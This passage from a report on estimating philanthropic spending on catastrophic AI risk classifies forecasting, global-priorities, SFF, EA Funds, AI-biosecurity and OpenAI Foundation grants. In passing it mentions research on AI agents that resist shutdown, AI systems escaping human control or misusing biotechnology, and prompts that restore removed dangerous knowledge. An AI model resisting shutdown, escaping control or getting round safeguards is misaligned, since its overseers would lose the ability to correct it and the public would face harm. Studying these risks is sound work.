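| FRI, forecasting benchmark | AI | $100,000 |
| FRI, general support | Forecasting | $10,080,000 |
| Metaculus, platform development | Forecasting | $2,750,000 |
| Total with the AI label | | $1,828,400 |
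| Total for all six | | $14,658,400 |

The label test counts about $1.83 million. Counting all forecasting gives $14.66 million, eight times as much. But these are six selected grants, including FRI's largest, so they only illustrate the effect. Measuring it would require every forecasting grant the funder made in a given period.

The four AI grants are less clearly about catastrophic risk than their label suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, an earlier version of the panel's record, described the experts as forecasting potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks. The later version lists AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. An estimator using McAleese's definition, which excludes labour market effects, might count the panel in full based on the first description but only in part based on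 the second.

The Metaculus tournaments are less directly related to risk, since the questions need not concern AI at all. The organisers learn how capable the models are. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026, though the bots were improving steadily. The pace of that improvement is useful to someone judging how soon AI might become dangerous, but much the same is true of any good benchmark.

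The funder said it supported the Metaculus platform to improve forecasts in areas such as AI and biosecurity. It didn't rank the two, and the platform also takes questions on many unrelated subjects. A total based on funders' motives should include some of the grant, but nobody outside the funder can say how much.

FRI's general support is the most important of the six to classify correctly and the hardest to judge, because the record doesn't give AI's share of the work on existential risk. The smaller FRI grants under Forecasting are just as mixed. One paid $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about the magnitude of AI risk, and it easily passes the subject test. Another, which paid $60,000 to analyse accuracy in old forecasting competitions, fails the test.

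### The Hypermind contracts

Some grants have a label that contradicts their description. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy hired the forecasting company Hypermind for $121,124 to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. The questions covered hardware and supercomputing, benchmark performance, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* assigns the contract to the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, as did Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance, was the grant investigator.

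Longterm Wiki's later listing, *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, tags the same contract "Forecasting" but keeps the old description, including its sentence about AI risk. The tag isn't a copying error by the wiki, because Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* also lists the tournament under Forecasting. That page records a second contract from the same month, for $147,180, which also has Forecasting as its focus area and AI risk in its description. Staff probably changed the focus-area field when they created the Forecasting area and left the descriptions alone. The same seems to have happened to a $100,000 Metaculus tournament on the future of machine learning.

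The three contracts total $368,304. Sorting by the focus-area column leaves them out, while searching the descriptions for "advanced artificial intelligence" finds them. Including them is closer to right, because they paid for forecasts about AI and the funder originally classed them as AI risk work. The sum is too small to change a yearly total much, but the error runs in the opposite direction from the MATS relabelling, so an estimator can't assume that old AI totals are always too high.

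Reclassifying every grant labeled Forecasting as AI spending would be a poor correction, because a third Hypermind contract, for $72,000, paid for forecasts about the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Does forecasting reduce AI risk?

Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued that donors connected with effective altruism should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. Animal welfare donors can point to hens out of cages, he wrote, and AI policy donors to bills that passed or nearly passed, but he knew of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. His figure is rough. He added up totals from funders' spreadsheets, and he agreed to correct his post after someone from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, denied having received the millions he mentioned.

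FRI's chief executive replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. He couldn't publish most of the details. The best public example he gave was FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters expected most existing AI benchmarks to saturate within a few years. He said this was part of why Open Philanthropy launched a call for better benchmarks. That is probably the call through which Open Philanthropy later funded FRI's own benchmark and the Metaculus tournaments. Open Philanthropy filed a $75,000 prize for the tournament's write-up under forecasting. If it was the same call, work that Open Philanthropy associated with forecasting helped lead to grants that it filed under AI.

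This did influence a decision, but a funder's choice to pay for benchmarks is only an indirect step toward reducing the risk of catastrophe. The private examples would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check them. Abramovitch also pointed out that people whose jobs depend on forecasting are likely to overrate it. The chief executive himself was unsure whether the research would have enough impact, and admitted that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

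Abramovitch posted the same essay on another forum, where he said he mostly meant forecasting in Tetlock's style, in which many people each spend a little time on a well-defined question. A forecaster who had worked on AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, agreed that the record so far wasn't great. He still thought the method could become quite useful for AI, because questions should be easier to define and trends easier to extrapolate as the most important events get closer.

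A spending total doesn't depend on who is right about this, just as ARENA's grant would count even if all its graduates went into finance. But the argument does give some evidence of what the money is for. One commenter pointed out that little was left of the chief executive's defence if you removed everything about AI, and suggested treating FRI's forecasting as a branch of AI safety. The chief executive mostly agreed. He said that most of FRI's funding had gone to projects about AI or to automating forecasting research, and proposed "AI measurement" as a funding category alongside technical safety, governance and field-building.

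That is a good reason to count most of FRI's general support, but not all of it, since his examples of AI projects include the economic effects of AI. It is not a reason to count forecasting in general. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described a recent large grant that started a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Its main benefit seemed to be better reasoning within the think tank. Another commenter thought that about $10 million a year of AI-focused funding went to forecasting, but only if the figure included AI 2027 and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Most estimators would already have METR in their AI total, so a separate forecasting line that included it would count it twice.

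For the six grants, share counting gives a more sensible answer than either total. Counting the four AI grants in full, 70% of FRI's general support and 30% of the Metaculus platform grant gives about $9.7 million. Both percentages are guesses, and FRI's matters far more. Each ten-point change in it moves the total by about $1 million, over half the combined value of the four AI grants.

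## General existential-risk research and funds with a wide mandate

FRI's work on existential risk is only partly about AI, and other researchers study even more general questions, such as how likely human extinction is from any cause, how bad it would be, and how much people now should give up to prevent it. This work overlaps with global priorities research, the study of "how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible" (as Open Philanthropy put it in one grant description), especially in the long run. Some groups call their work macrostrategy, meaning research on which large developments will most affect the long-term future.

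General research on existential risk applies to AI as much as to other dangers. A philosopher who shows that preventing extinction is worth a great deal of money strengthens the case for AI safety research, but also the case for tracking asteroids. An estimator who counted the philosopher's salary as AI spending for that reason would have to count it as asteroid spending too. General research counts as AI work only when the researchers' questions are mostly about AI, and an organisation's name is poor evidence of that.

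### Three research organisations

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute, which shared its building, has also closed, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2025). Open Philanthropy filed its first grant to GPI under supporting effective altruism. It then put $3.33 million in 2021 under "Other Areas" and three more grants from 2022 and 2023, totaling $7.88 million, under Global Catastrophic Risks. None of these labels mentions AI, so the label test counts none of this money as spending on AI risk.

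The motive is hard to determine. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2023) describes the last grant ($3,078,461) as money for operational costs at a centre that does "foundational cause prioritization research", which compares causes to find where resources do the most good.

There is better evidence for the subject test, because the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists publications by topic. About 100 are in philosophy, and 13 of those are under "Risks From Artificial Intelligence", including several on how to design an AI agent that won't resist being switched off. Another nine are about digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them if so. Those nine are about AI, but mostly not about the danger it poses to people. The rest of the philosophy list is largely about population ethics, the long-term future and how to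 act on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. One report calculates the cost-effectiveness of looking for asteroids.

Going by the philosophy list, about 13% of the 2023 grant, or $400,000, paid for work on AI risk. This measure is crude because it counts short and long working papers equally and includes some by people who weren't on GPI's staff. All 13 AI risk papers date from 2023 or later, so 13% is almost certainly too high for the 2021 grant. At least one of them argues against a common reason for worrying about AI, that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate. It should still count, since work on a risk includes estimating its size.

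Forethought has moved further towards AI. The grant description quoted above was for the Forethought Foundation, which received about $349,000 from Open Philanthropy to promote academic research on global priorities, filed under global catastrophic risks. An organisation called Forethought, apparently the foundation's successor, now researches "how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI", in its leader's words. An estimator who relied only on the old description would leave out an organisation that now easily passes the subject test.

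Forethought's funding is also hard to trace. Its leader says that Coefficient Giving recommends the organisation to other donors, but that Good Ventures confirmed Forethought didn't currently fit its own preferences. Gifts from those other donors will probably never appear in Coefficient's public database, so whether Forethought's grants are recorded matters more than how they are labelled.

Rethink Priorities is the hardest of the three to classify because it does many kinds of research. Open Philanthropy gave it a single grant of $2.1 million for work on animal welfare, global health, "worldview investigations" (research on the assumptions behind choices between causes), surveys and existential security, and for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Only the institute is explicitly about AI. If the six shared the money equally, which is a guess, AI's share was $350,000, or $700,000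 if the existential security programme is counted in full.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoids this problem by listing teams separately. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $28,000 for Rethink Priorities' AI strategy team and $166,000 for its worldview team. Rethink Priorities also receives money on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ($572,000) and the Centre for AI Security and Access ($325,000). An estimator who sorted the list by receiving charity would count $1.09 million as going to a general research organisation, although about 85% of it was for teams with AI in their names.

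### The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund

If Coefficient Giving supported an institute like GPI today, the money would probably come from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund. The fund supports academic research, fellowships, field-building and career changes. Coefficient Giving says the fund covers work that "falls outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds", but also that it focuses primarily on advanced AI and bioengineering.

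The definition is based on which budget pays for a grant, which is a poor guide to the grant's subject. A fellowship for students of existential risk can fall outside the AI fund because another team runs it, even if most of the students work on AI.

The label test can legitimately either exclude or include all of the fund's grants, because the fund's definition and its stated focus conflict. Read literally, the definition excludes every grant from an AI total. Manifund included them all, which raised its figure for Coefficient in 2025 by about a quarter.

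Under the subject test, an estimator has to classify the fund's grants one by one, counting a career grant to someone moving into AI governance but not one to an epidemiologist. This recently became harder. Manifund reports that in September 2026 Coefficient handed its career transition programme to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot makes grants for both AI safety and biosecurity. One large grant to BlueDot may now replace Coefficient's individual career grants, and the estimator will have to look in BlueDot's records for the recipients.

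The motive test favours counting most, but not all, of the fund. The fund is run by the director of the capacity-building team, and one member of that team says it focuses mostly on AI. But Coefficient names bioengineering alongside AI without ranking them, and some of the money strengthens the effective altruism movement, which has other aims. Counting anywhere from half to nine-tenths of the fund would be defensible.

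The same share would be badly wrong for some funds with almost the same name. Founders Pledge launched a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that builds on its research into conflict between great powers. Its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) has a chapter on defusing great power competition, and grantees such as Pacific Forum and Inter Mediate appear under diplomatic channels. One project the fund said it might support is an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would reduce the near-term risk of escalation and might also serve as a starting point for governing more advanced AI. The subject test would probably count that project, since Berger and Oehlsen's worries include accidental escalation by military AI, but it would leave out most of the diplomacy.

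### Sorting 89 organisations

SFF has neither an AI fund nor a biosecurity fund, so an estimator can't classify its grants by fund. Its list gives each grantee's name, the amount and the purpose, which is nearly always general support, so the estimator has to look up what each organisation does.

An independent analyst estimated how much of SFF's 2025 round went to each cause. After a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations, the analyst assigned each to one or two causes, based only on its work over the previous two years. The minimum for each cause counts only grants to organisations that the analyst was highly confident worked mainly or solely on it. The maximum adds the whole grant of every organisation that had it as one of two causes, assuming SFF meant all the money for that cause. The analyst's best guess is the average of the two.

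| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17m | $30.62m | $29.40m |
| Biosecurity | $2.25m | $2.88m | $2.57m |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03m | $0.29m | $0.16m |
| Various | $1.32m | $2.89m | $2.11m |
| Sum | $31.78m | $36.69m | $34.23m |

Only the midpoints add up to the size of the round. The minimums leave out $2.46 million that went to organisations with two causes, and the maximums count that money twice. The gap between AI's minimum and maximum is the same amount, to the dollar, so AI must have been one of the two causes for every organisation that the analyst found hard to place.

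The midpoint is a simple form of share counting. If *L* is the minimum and *U* the maximum, the midpoint is

L + ½(U − L)

which counts the clear AI organisations in full and half of each mixed one. Nobody has to argue about whether a particular organisation is 40% or 60% AI. The midpoint can be wrong by at most half the gap, or $1.23 million, and only if every mixed organisation turns out to be entirely about AI or not about it at all.

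The boundary matters little here because little money went to borderline grants. AI's share of the round is 82% at the minimum and 89% at the maximum. The largest grants went to organisations such as the AI Futures Project ($2.0 million) and the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million), which are clearly AI organisations. General catastrophic-risk work had almost disappeared. The $30,000 minimum for other catastrophic risks is exactly what SFF recommended for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, so this was probably the only organisation the analyst placed wholly in that category.

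Other choices change the figure more. Manifund's summary table, which is supposed to cover only AI safety, gives SFF $35 million for 2025, essentially the whole round. That is about $5.6 million more than the analyst's midpoint, and more than twice the gap between the analyst's bounds. SFF also recommended $9.7 million of the total as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors contribute too. Estimating actual spending would require knowing how many of those pledges grantees claimed.

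The analyst's bounds also cover AI work in general, not just catastrophic AI risk, so $28.2 million isn't a true minimum for catastrophic risk. The round included $170,000 for a responsible AI lab at Cornell, which probably wouldn't meet McAleese's definition because he leaves out fairness. However, the analyst counted forecasting and effective altruism community-building among the "various" causes, and an estimator who regards Metaculus's platform as partly AI work would add some of the $750,000 it received.

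### Why the share was lower in 2024

For 2024, McAleese classified $13.2 million of SFF's $19.9 million in grants as AI safety, or about two thirds. A rougher classification of the same grants, probably by the analyst who later did the 2025 round, gives $15.0 million out of $21.1 million. The totals differ partly because the second includes early grants that turned out larger than SFF's final recommendations. Still, the estimates of AI spending differ by $1.8 million in a much smaller round, so the choice of what to count as AI safety mattered more.

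Organisations with general mandates account for much of the uncertainty. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $1.08 million and is tagged "AI, Bio, GCR policy" in the rougher classification, which is accurate but doesn't show how much of the money to count as AI spending. Global Shield's $424,000 is listed under catastrophic-risk policy, although Open Philanthropy labelled its own grant to Global Shield as AI. GPI's $252,000 is listed under "other". Counting only the organisations tagged solely as AI gives about $13.0 million, close to McAleese's figure.

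The increase from about two thirds in 2024 to 86% in 2025 probably reflects both real change and different sorting. The analyst thinks that SFF used to fund more nuclear work, general resilience and cause prioritisation, and that many past grantees have moved into AI in the last year or two. The analyst judged organisations on recent work alone, which counted those moves in full. Sorting organisations by their founding missions would show a smaller increase.

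### Freedom and Fairness

The 2026 round was almost twice as large. SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund, with $34.10 million from Jaan Tallinn and $29.03 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also Coefficient Giving's main funder, so an estimator should check that his share isn't in both SFF's and Coefficient Giving's lists.

SFF's rounds have three tracks, each with its own evaluators, called recommenders. They estimate how valuable additional money would be for each applicant, and the funder decides how much to rely on each recommender. SFF also averages all the recommenders' estimates to create a "synthetic mean recommender". An organisation's grant is the sum of what it gets from the three tracks and the synthetic mean recommender.

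| Source of the recommendation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $13.99m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $1.80m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic mean | $3.58m | $10.40m |
| Total | $34.33m | $63.13m |

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) belong in the count alongside its Main Track because, despite their names, SFF defines both in terms of AI. For 2026, SFF asked Freedom Track applicants how to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and Fairness Track applicants how to use AI to empower people who have little power. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) argues that making AI serve these values is also a necessary step towards reducing later risks to humanity.

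If an estimator accepts that argument, both tracks pass the motive test. The subject test is stricter. Berger and Oehlsen list using AI to entrench a tyranny as a catastrophic misuse, so much of the Freedom Track would pass. Unequal access to AI's benefits is a serious problem but not a catastrophe in the sense used here, so a project only about that would fail.

In practice, a grant's track shows who recommended it but is a poor guide to its subject. Recommenders in all three tracks receive every eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders gave $1.56 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with human extinction from AI, and provided all $30,000 of the funding for feeding people after disasters. The Fairness Track's recommenders gave $318,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Freedom Track's recommenders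 allocated almost $14 million that year, but applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million. SFF says its recommenders crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions became less meaningful.

Until someone sorts the 2026 grantees, applying the previous year's 86% gives an estimate of about $54 million. The estimate is weak because a second funder with his own preferences provided nearly half the money.

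SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each. It expected to announce the recommendations by the end of November. An AI total should exclude these rounds, apart from any grants that are themselves about AI, and their separate headings make that easy. However, SFF's reasons for the self-enhancement round include the danger that AI could replace the human species, and it hopes that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI. Under the motive test, a grant for research on human intelligence might therefore count as AI risk spending, which would surprise most readers of the total.

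### From the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants, totaling less than $35 million. McAleese saved a great deal of work by estimating a single AI fraction for the whole fund instead of classifying each grant. For 2023 he used two thirds, or about $4.3 million out of $6.67 million. For 2024 he estimated that $4 million out of $5.4 million, nearly three quarters, went to AI safety. He thought about half of the $20 million the fund had granted up to his first estimate had gone to AI.

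So the share rose over time, and applying the 2023 fraction to every year would overstate the earlier ones. Two thirds of the $20 million is $13.3 million, while McAleese found about $10 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead confirms the trend in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), where he writes that its remit was broadly longtermist but that it had become mostly focused on AI risk over the last few years. For a single year the error is small, since ten percentage points of the 2023 grants is less than $700,000.

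In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, whose rules set a narrower scope. The new fund's main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk through technical AI safety and governance, along with field-building and forecasting that support them. For now, it funds biological and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI. EA Funds says it has seen fewer good opportunities in those areas and lacks expertise in them, so the rule could change if the fund hired people with that expertise.

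The fund will also support work on digital sentience and on "flourishing futures", which means making the future go well beyond avoiding catastrophe. EA Funds expects both to be a small minority of grants. A label test that counts the whole fund will include them, even though they aren't about catastrophic risk. An estimator would have removed pandemic grants from the total for the fund's predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of the grants to remove from the new fund's total are also about AI, so a keyword search won't pick them out.

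In *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds advises donors who doubt that AI will be transformative to give elsewhere, because the fund focuses "almost exclusively on AI and its implications". The Long-Term Future Fund was never that explicit about AI, and it would be wrong to treat the two as one continuous series. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, takes the same view for a different purpose in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It had evaluated the old fund but decided that it couldn't rely on that evaluation for a new fund with a different scope and team. If the share of money going to AI jumped from three quarters to nearly all between 2024 and 2027, the change in scope would be part of the reason.

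In the changeover, the old fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, to distribute mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. It also gave the Transformative AI Fund a seed grant of about $0.9 million. Adding up all three without subtracting these transfers would count that money twice.

EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports with totals by cause area, the first due before the end of 2026. The totals will include grants too sensitive to list individually, which outside estimators could not otherwise classify. Manifund found none of the new fund's grants in the public database on 1 November.

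## Work where AI and biological risk meet

The Transformative AI Fund pays for biological work only where it overlaps with AI, so its staff have to decide where that overlap ends. Anyone estimating spending on catastrophic AI risk has to make the same decision about any biosecurity grant. If AI helps people make dangerous pathogens, work that stops those pathogens is partly a defence against the misuse of AI.

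Making a pathogen takes practical skill, and AI models can now give some of the advice that an experienced colleague would. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, frontier models score higher than every human expert the organisation has tested, even in the expert's own field. SecureBio has one team that evaluates AI models and another that detects outbreaks. Coefficient Giving (2026) describes two ways AI could raise existential risk through biology: people with bad intentions could build novel weapons more easily, and capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm.

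Some biosecurity grants pay for work on AI models directly, while others pay for work that would be much the same if AI didn't exist.

### Testing what models will help with

The clearest cases are grants for testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Safety Fund has made several. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now manages it. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two early grants. SecureBio used one to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, that test whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights, a research company, used the other to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

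A model that does well on written questions may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. To test this, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic prevention nonprofit, funded a study in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. The Hewlett Foundation is funding related work at the University of Virginia, where researchers will examine how closely benchmark scores track real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026). Hewlett isn't in Manifund's main table of AI safety funders, so an estimate that started from that table would miss the grant.

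The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in its latest round. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the grantees but not the individual amounts. Judging by their titles, about four of the projects concern biology, including one in which SecureBio tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. If each of the four received the average grant, together they received about $1.8 million. A tally of biosecurity spending could include the same $1.8 million.

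The AI Safety Fund's label is a good guide to the subject of its biosecurity grants, because its biosecurity *RFP* (2024) required projects to focus on frontier AI models, their applications, or related tools. It is harder to tell how much of the money was philanthropic. Some came from the four companies and some from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, whose gifts may already be counted in their own totals. The amounts are small, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

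Coefficient Giving funds the same kind of testing under the label of biosecurity. In its 2026 biosecurity call, it said its main interests where AI and biology meet were AI evaluations credible enough to prompt action, and safeguards that detect or deter misuse. Both came under the biosecurity team. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 doesn't include the biosecurity fund, so it would leave out any such grants made that year. The subject test and the motive test would both include them.

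Manifund lists BlueDot Impact among AI safety funders, but all ten projects that BlueDot was inviting people to take on with its seed grants in November 2026 were in biosecurity.

### Safeguards on models and design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, rather than mainly on ordinary text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) gives the example of a model that can predict the effects of genetic changes and help scientists design DNA at the scale of a whole genome. A chatbot that can operate such a tool could make it available to people who couldn't use it alone.

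Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, though according to the AI Safety Fund's call, clever prompts or further training can usually bring it back. They can also train classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, or let outsiders use a tool without giving them the model itself. The AI Safety Fund gave Faculty AI a grant to automate red-teaming for biosecurity risks. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

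Safeguards meet the subject and motive tests as easily as model evaluations do, if the estimator accepts that a specialised design tool can pose a catastrophic AI risk. McAleese's definition refers to risks from advanced AI, so it may not cover a small model that only designs proteins.

The California Institute of Technology has a project in the same round called "AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel". One reason to count it is that the threats are probably proteins designed to act like a known toxin while looking different, which a misused AI design tool might produce. The project's own use of AI is not a reason to count it, because work that uses AI is not necessarily about danger from AI.

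### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. An attacker who had learned from a chatbot how to assemble a virus would still need the DNA, so screening can stop an attack that the AI company's safeguards missed.

AI also makes screening harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) discusses a US Senate bill introduced in February 2026 that would make screening compulsory. Analysts have warned that the bill relies on finding sequences similar to known threats, while AI tools can design a dangerous agent whose sequence isn't on any list.

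AI companies regard screening as their concern. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The think tank IFP published *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) in a series on preparing the world for advanced AI.

Older grants for DNA screening don't mention AI. Open Philanthropy gave the MIT Media Lab $890,000 over three years for research on secure ways to screen DNA orders, filed the grant under biosecurity and gave no AI-related reason for it. The grant fails the label test and, judging by its description, the other two. A new grant to catch AI-designed sequences would pass the subject test, and Coefficient's 2026 call lists screening under a heading that emphasises the intersection of AI and biology. An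 estimator therefore has to read screening grants one at a time and check their dates.

### Respirators and early warning

General defences work against a pathogen from any source. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient's biosecurity fund, argues for them in *The Four Pillars*. He favours elastomeric respirators, reusable masks that cost about $20–80 each and protect roughly ten times as well as disposable N95 masks. People can wear them before anyone has identified the pathogen. Longterm Wiki's copy of a 2023 record, *Convergent Research — Biosecurity Projects*, lists $400,000 for protective equipment, outbreak monitoring and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects occupied rooms.

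Early detection is the most useful example for an estimator, because two funders have paid for it under different headings. SecureBio sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance what to look for, so it could detect an engineered virus that isn't on any list. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, apparently an earlier name for this work, and filed the grant under biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation has now given SecureBio's detection team $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend its swab programme to three more cities.

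The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio can pay only for detection, although SecureBio is well known for testing AI models. SecureBio's AI team, which evaluates OpenAI's models among others, has separate leadership and budgets.

Some grants for work on biological risk have no particular link to AI, such as Coefficient's support for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise them. Coefficient treats this as a separate danger from AI because researchers with good intentions could create the bacteria.

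| Grant | Label test | Subject test | Motive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, tests of AI agents (AI Safety Fund) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI evaluations under Coefficient's biosecurity fund | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIT Media Lab, DNA screening | No | No | Probably not |
| SecureBio, detection (Open Philanthropy) | No | No | Unclear |
| SecureBio, detection (OpenAI Foundation) | Yes | No | Probably |
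| Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund | No | No | No |

If the aim is to measure work on AI risk, the label test makes two errors. It excludes AI evaluations because a biosecurity team paid for them, and it includes wastewater sequencing because the funder's programme has AI in its name.

### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

That programme is large enough to distort a total for the whole field. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Taylor, named three starting areas for AI resilience in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*: the effects of AI on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. By June, Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, had added cybersecurity in *Resilience in the age of AI* and said that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants. He regards the economic effects of AI as part of the same agenda, but the foundation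 is handling them separately because of their scale.

Very little has appeared since. On 1 October the June essay was still the latest news on resilience on the OpenAI Foundation home page, and a month later Manifund found no list of grants. The SecureBio grant is public because SecureBio announced it. It fits the biological part of the programme so closely that it is probably one of the grants Zaremba meant.

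The foundation has published more about its work on health, including over $125 million for scientific datasets. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) places these under life sciences. The datasets will help people train AI models, but funding them isn't spending on AI risk. Neither is most of the $815 million in commitments across all programmes that Manifund cites from a September press report. The foundation's promise of $25 billion doesn't help with an estimate either, because it covers both curing diseases and resilience, and Zaremba didn't divide it between them.

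Each of the four areas needs a separate decision about whether its grants count. The model safety area covers independent evaluation, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research, all of which count under any definition.

In the biological area, Zaremba wants both to keep expertise, equipment and materials from people who would misuse them and to pay for protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medicines. Taylor's description covered "both naturally occurring and AI enabled outbreaks", so it is hard to claim that the whole area is about AI.

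The foundation expects to spend heavily on cybersecurity for important organisations that can't afford good defences. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid could be catastrophic, but a grant that helps a small hospital update its software is mostly ordinary security work. Zaremba also mentions preparing for new security problems from artificial general intelligence, and there would be a stronger case for counting grants for that work as spending on catastrophic AI risk.

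Research on young people concerns their learning, development and relationships. These matters are serious, but McAleese's definition would exclude them because they aren't global catastrophes.

Zaremba didn't say how the $130 million divides among the four areas, so the table below uses two invented splits. One gives each area $32.5 million. The other gives biology $65 million, cybersecurity $30 million, model safety $25 million and young people $10 million.

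| What the estimator counts | Even split | Split that favours biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety only | $32.5m | $25m |
| Model safety and biology | $65m | $90m |
| Those two and cybersecurity | $97.5m | $120m |
| The whole programme | $130m | $130m |

Under either split, the whole programme is at least four times the narrow count, and adding biology alone at least doubles that count. Only a small amount can be firmly subtracted from the $130 million. If the SecureBio grant is part of that sum, about 13% went to general biological defence, and a count that excludes such defence can't be much above $113 million.

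Manifund's AI safety table lists the foundation's expected giving for 2026 as $250 million. The estimate is based partly on Zaremba's statement, so it probably includes air filters and research on teenagers. If model safety were a quarter of the total, the narrow figure would be about $62 million.

An estimator should also keep the foundation separate from OpenAI the company. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company committed $1 billion to cyberdefence in September 2026, largely through AI tools, training and technical help. Confusing that with the foundation's cybersecurity grants would multiply the programme's total almost ninefold. The company has also given vetted developers access to a biology model through the programme described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.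 It has funded the Nuclear Threat Initiative to study how experts can share information about AI-related biological threats. That grant came from a total of just $1 million for 14 organisations, as Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported.

A new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity raises the same issue. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government is providing £100 million and the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access. Government money isn't philanthropy, and a company's valuation of its own credits isn't comparable with a cash grant.

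### Should general biological defence count?

SecureBio makes the best practical case for counting spending on biological defences. It argues that the world will need defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards. A safeguard protects only the model it is built into, so if someone releases a capable model without one, an attacker can use that model instead. A respirator would still work against the resulting pathogen, and against one made by an AI system that had escaped human control. Someone whose only concern was AI might reasonably spend all their money on masks and air filters, and a total that left out that money would understate what people were doing about AI.

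Almost any spending on resilience would qualify by this reasoning. AI could help someone attack a power grid, so backup generators would count. It could help someone engineer a crop disease, so food stockpiles would count, and Coefficient's biosecurity call lists stockpiles among the things it might fund. If AI puts people out of work, unemployment benefits would count too. The total would include much of what governments spend to protect people, and readers would learn very little about AI from it.

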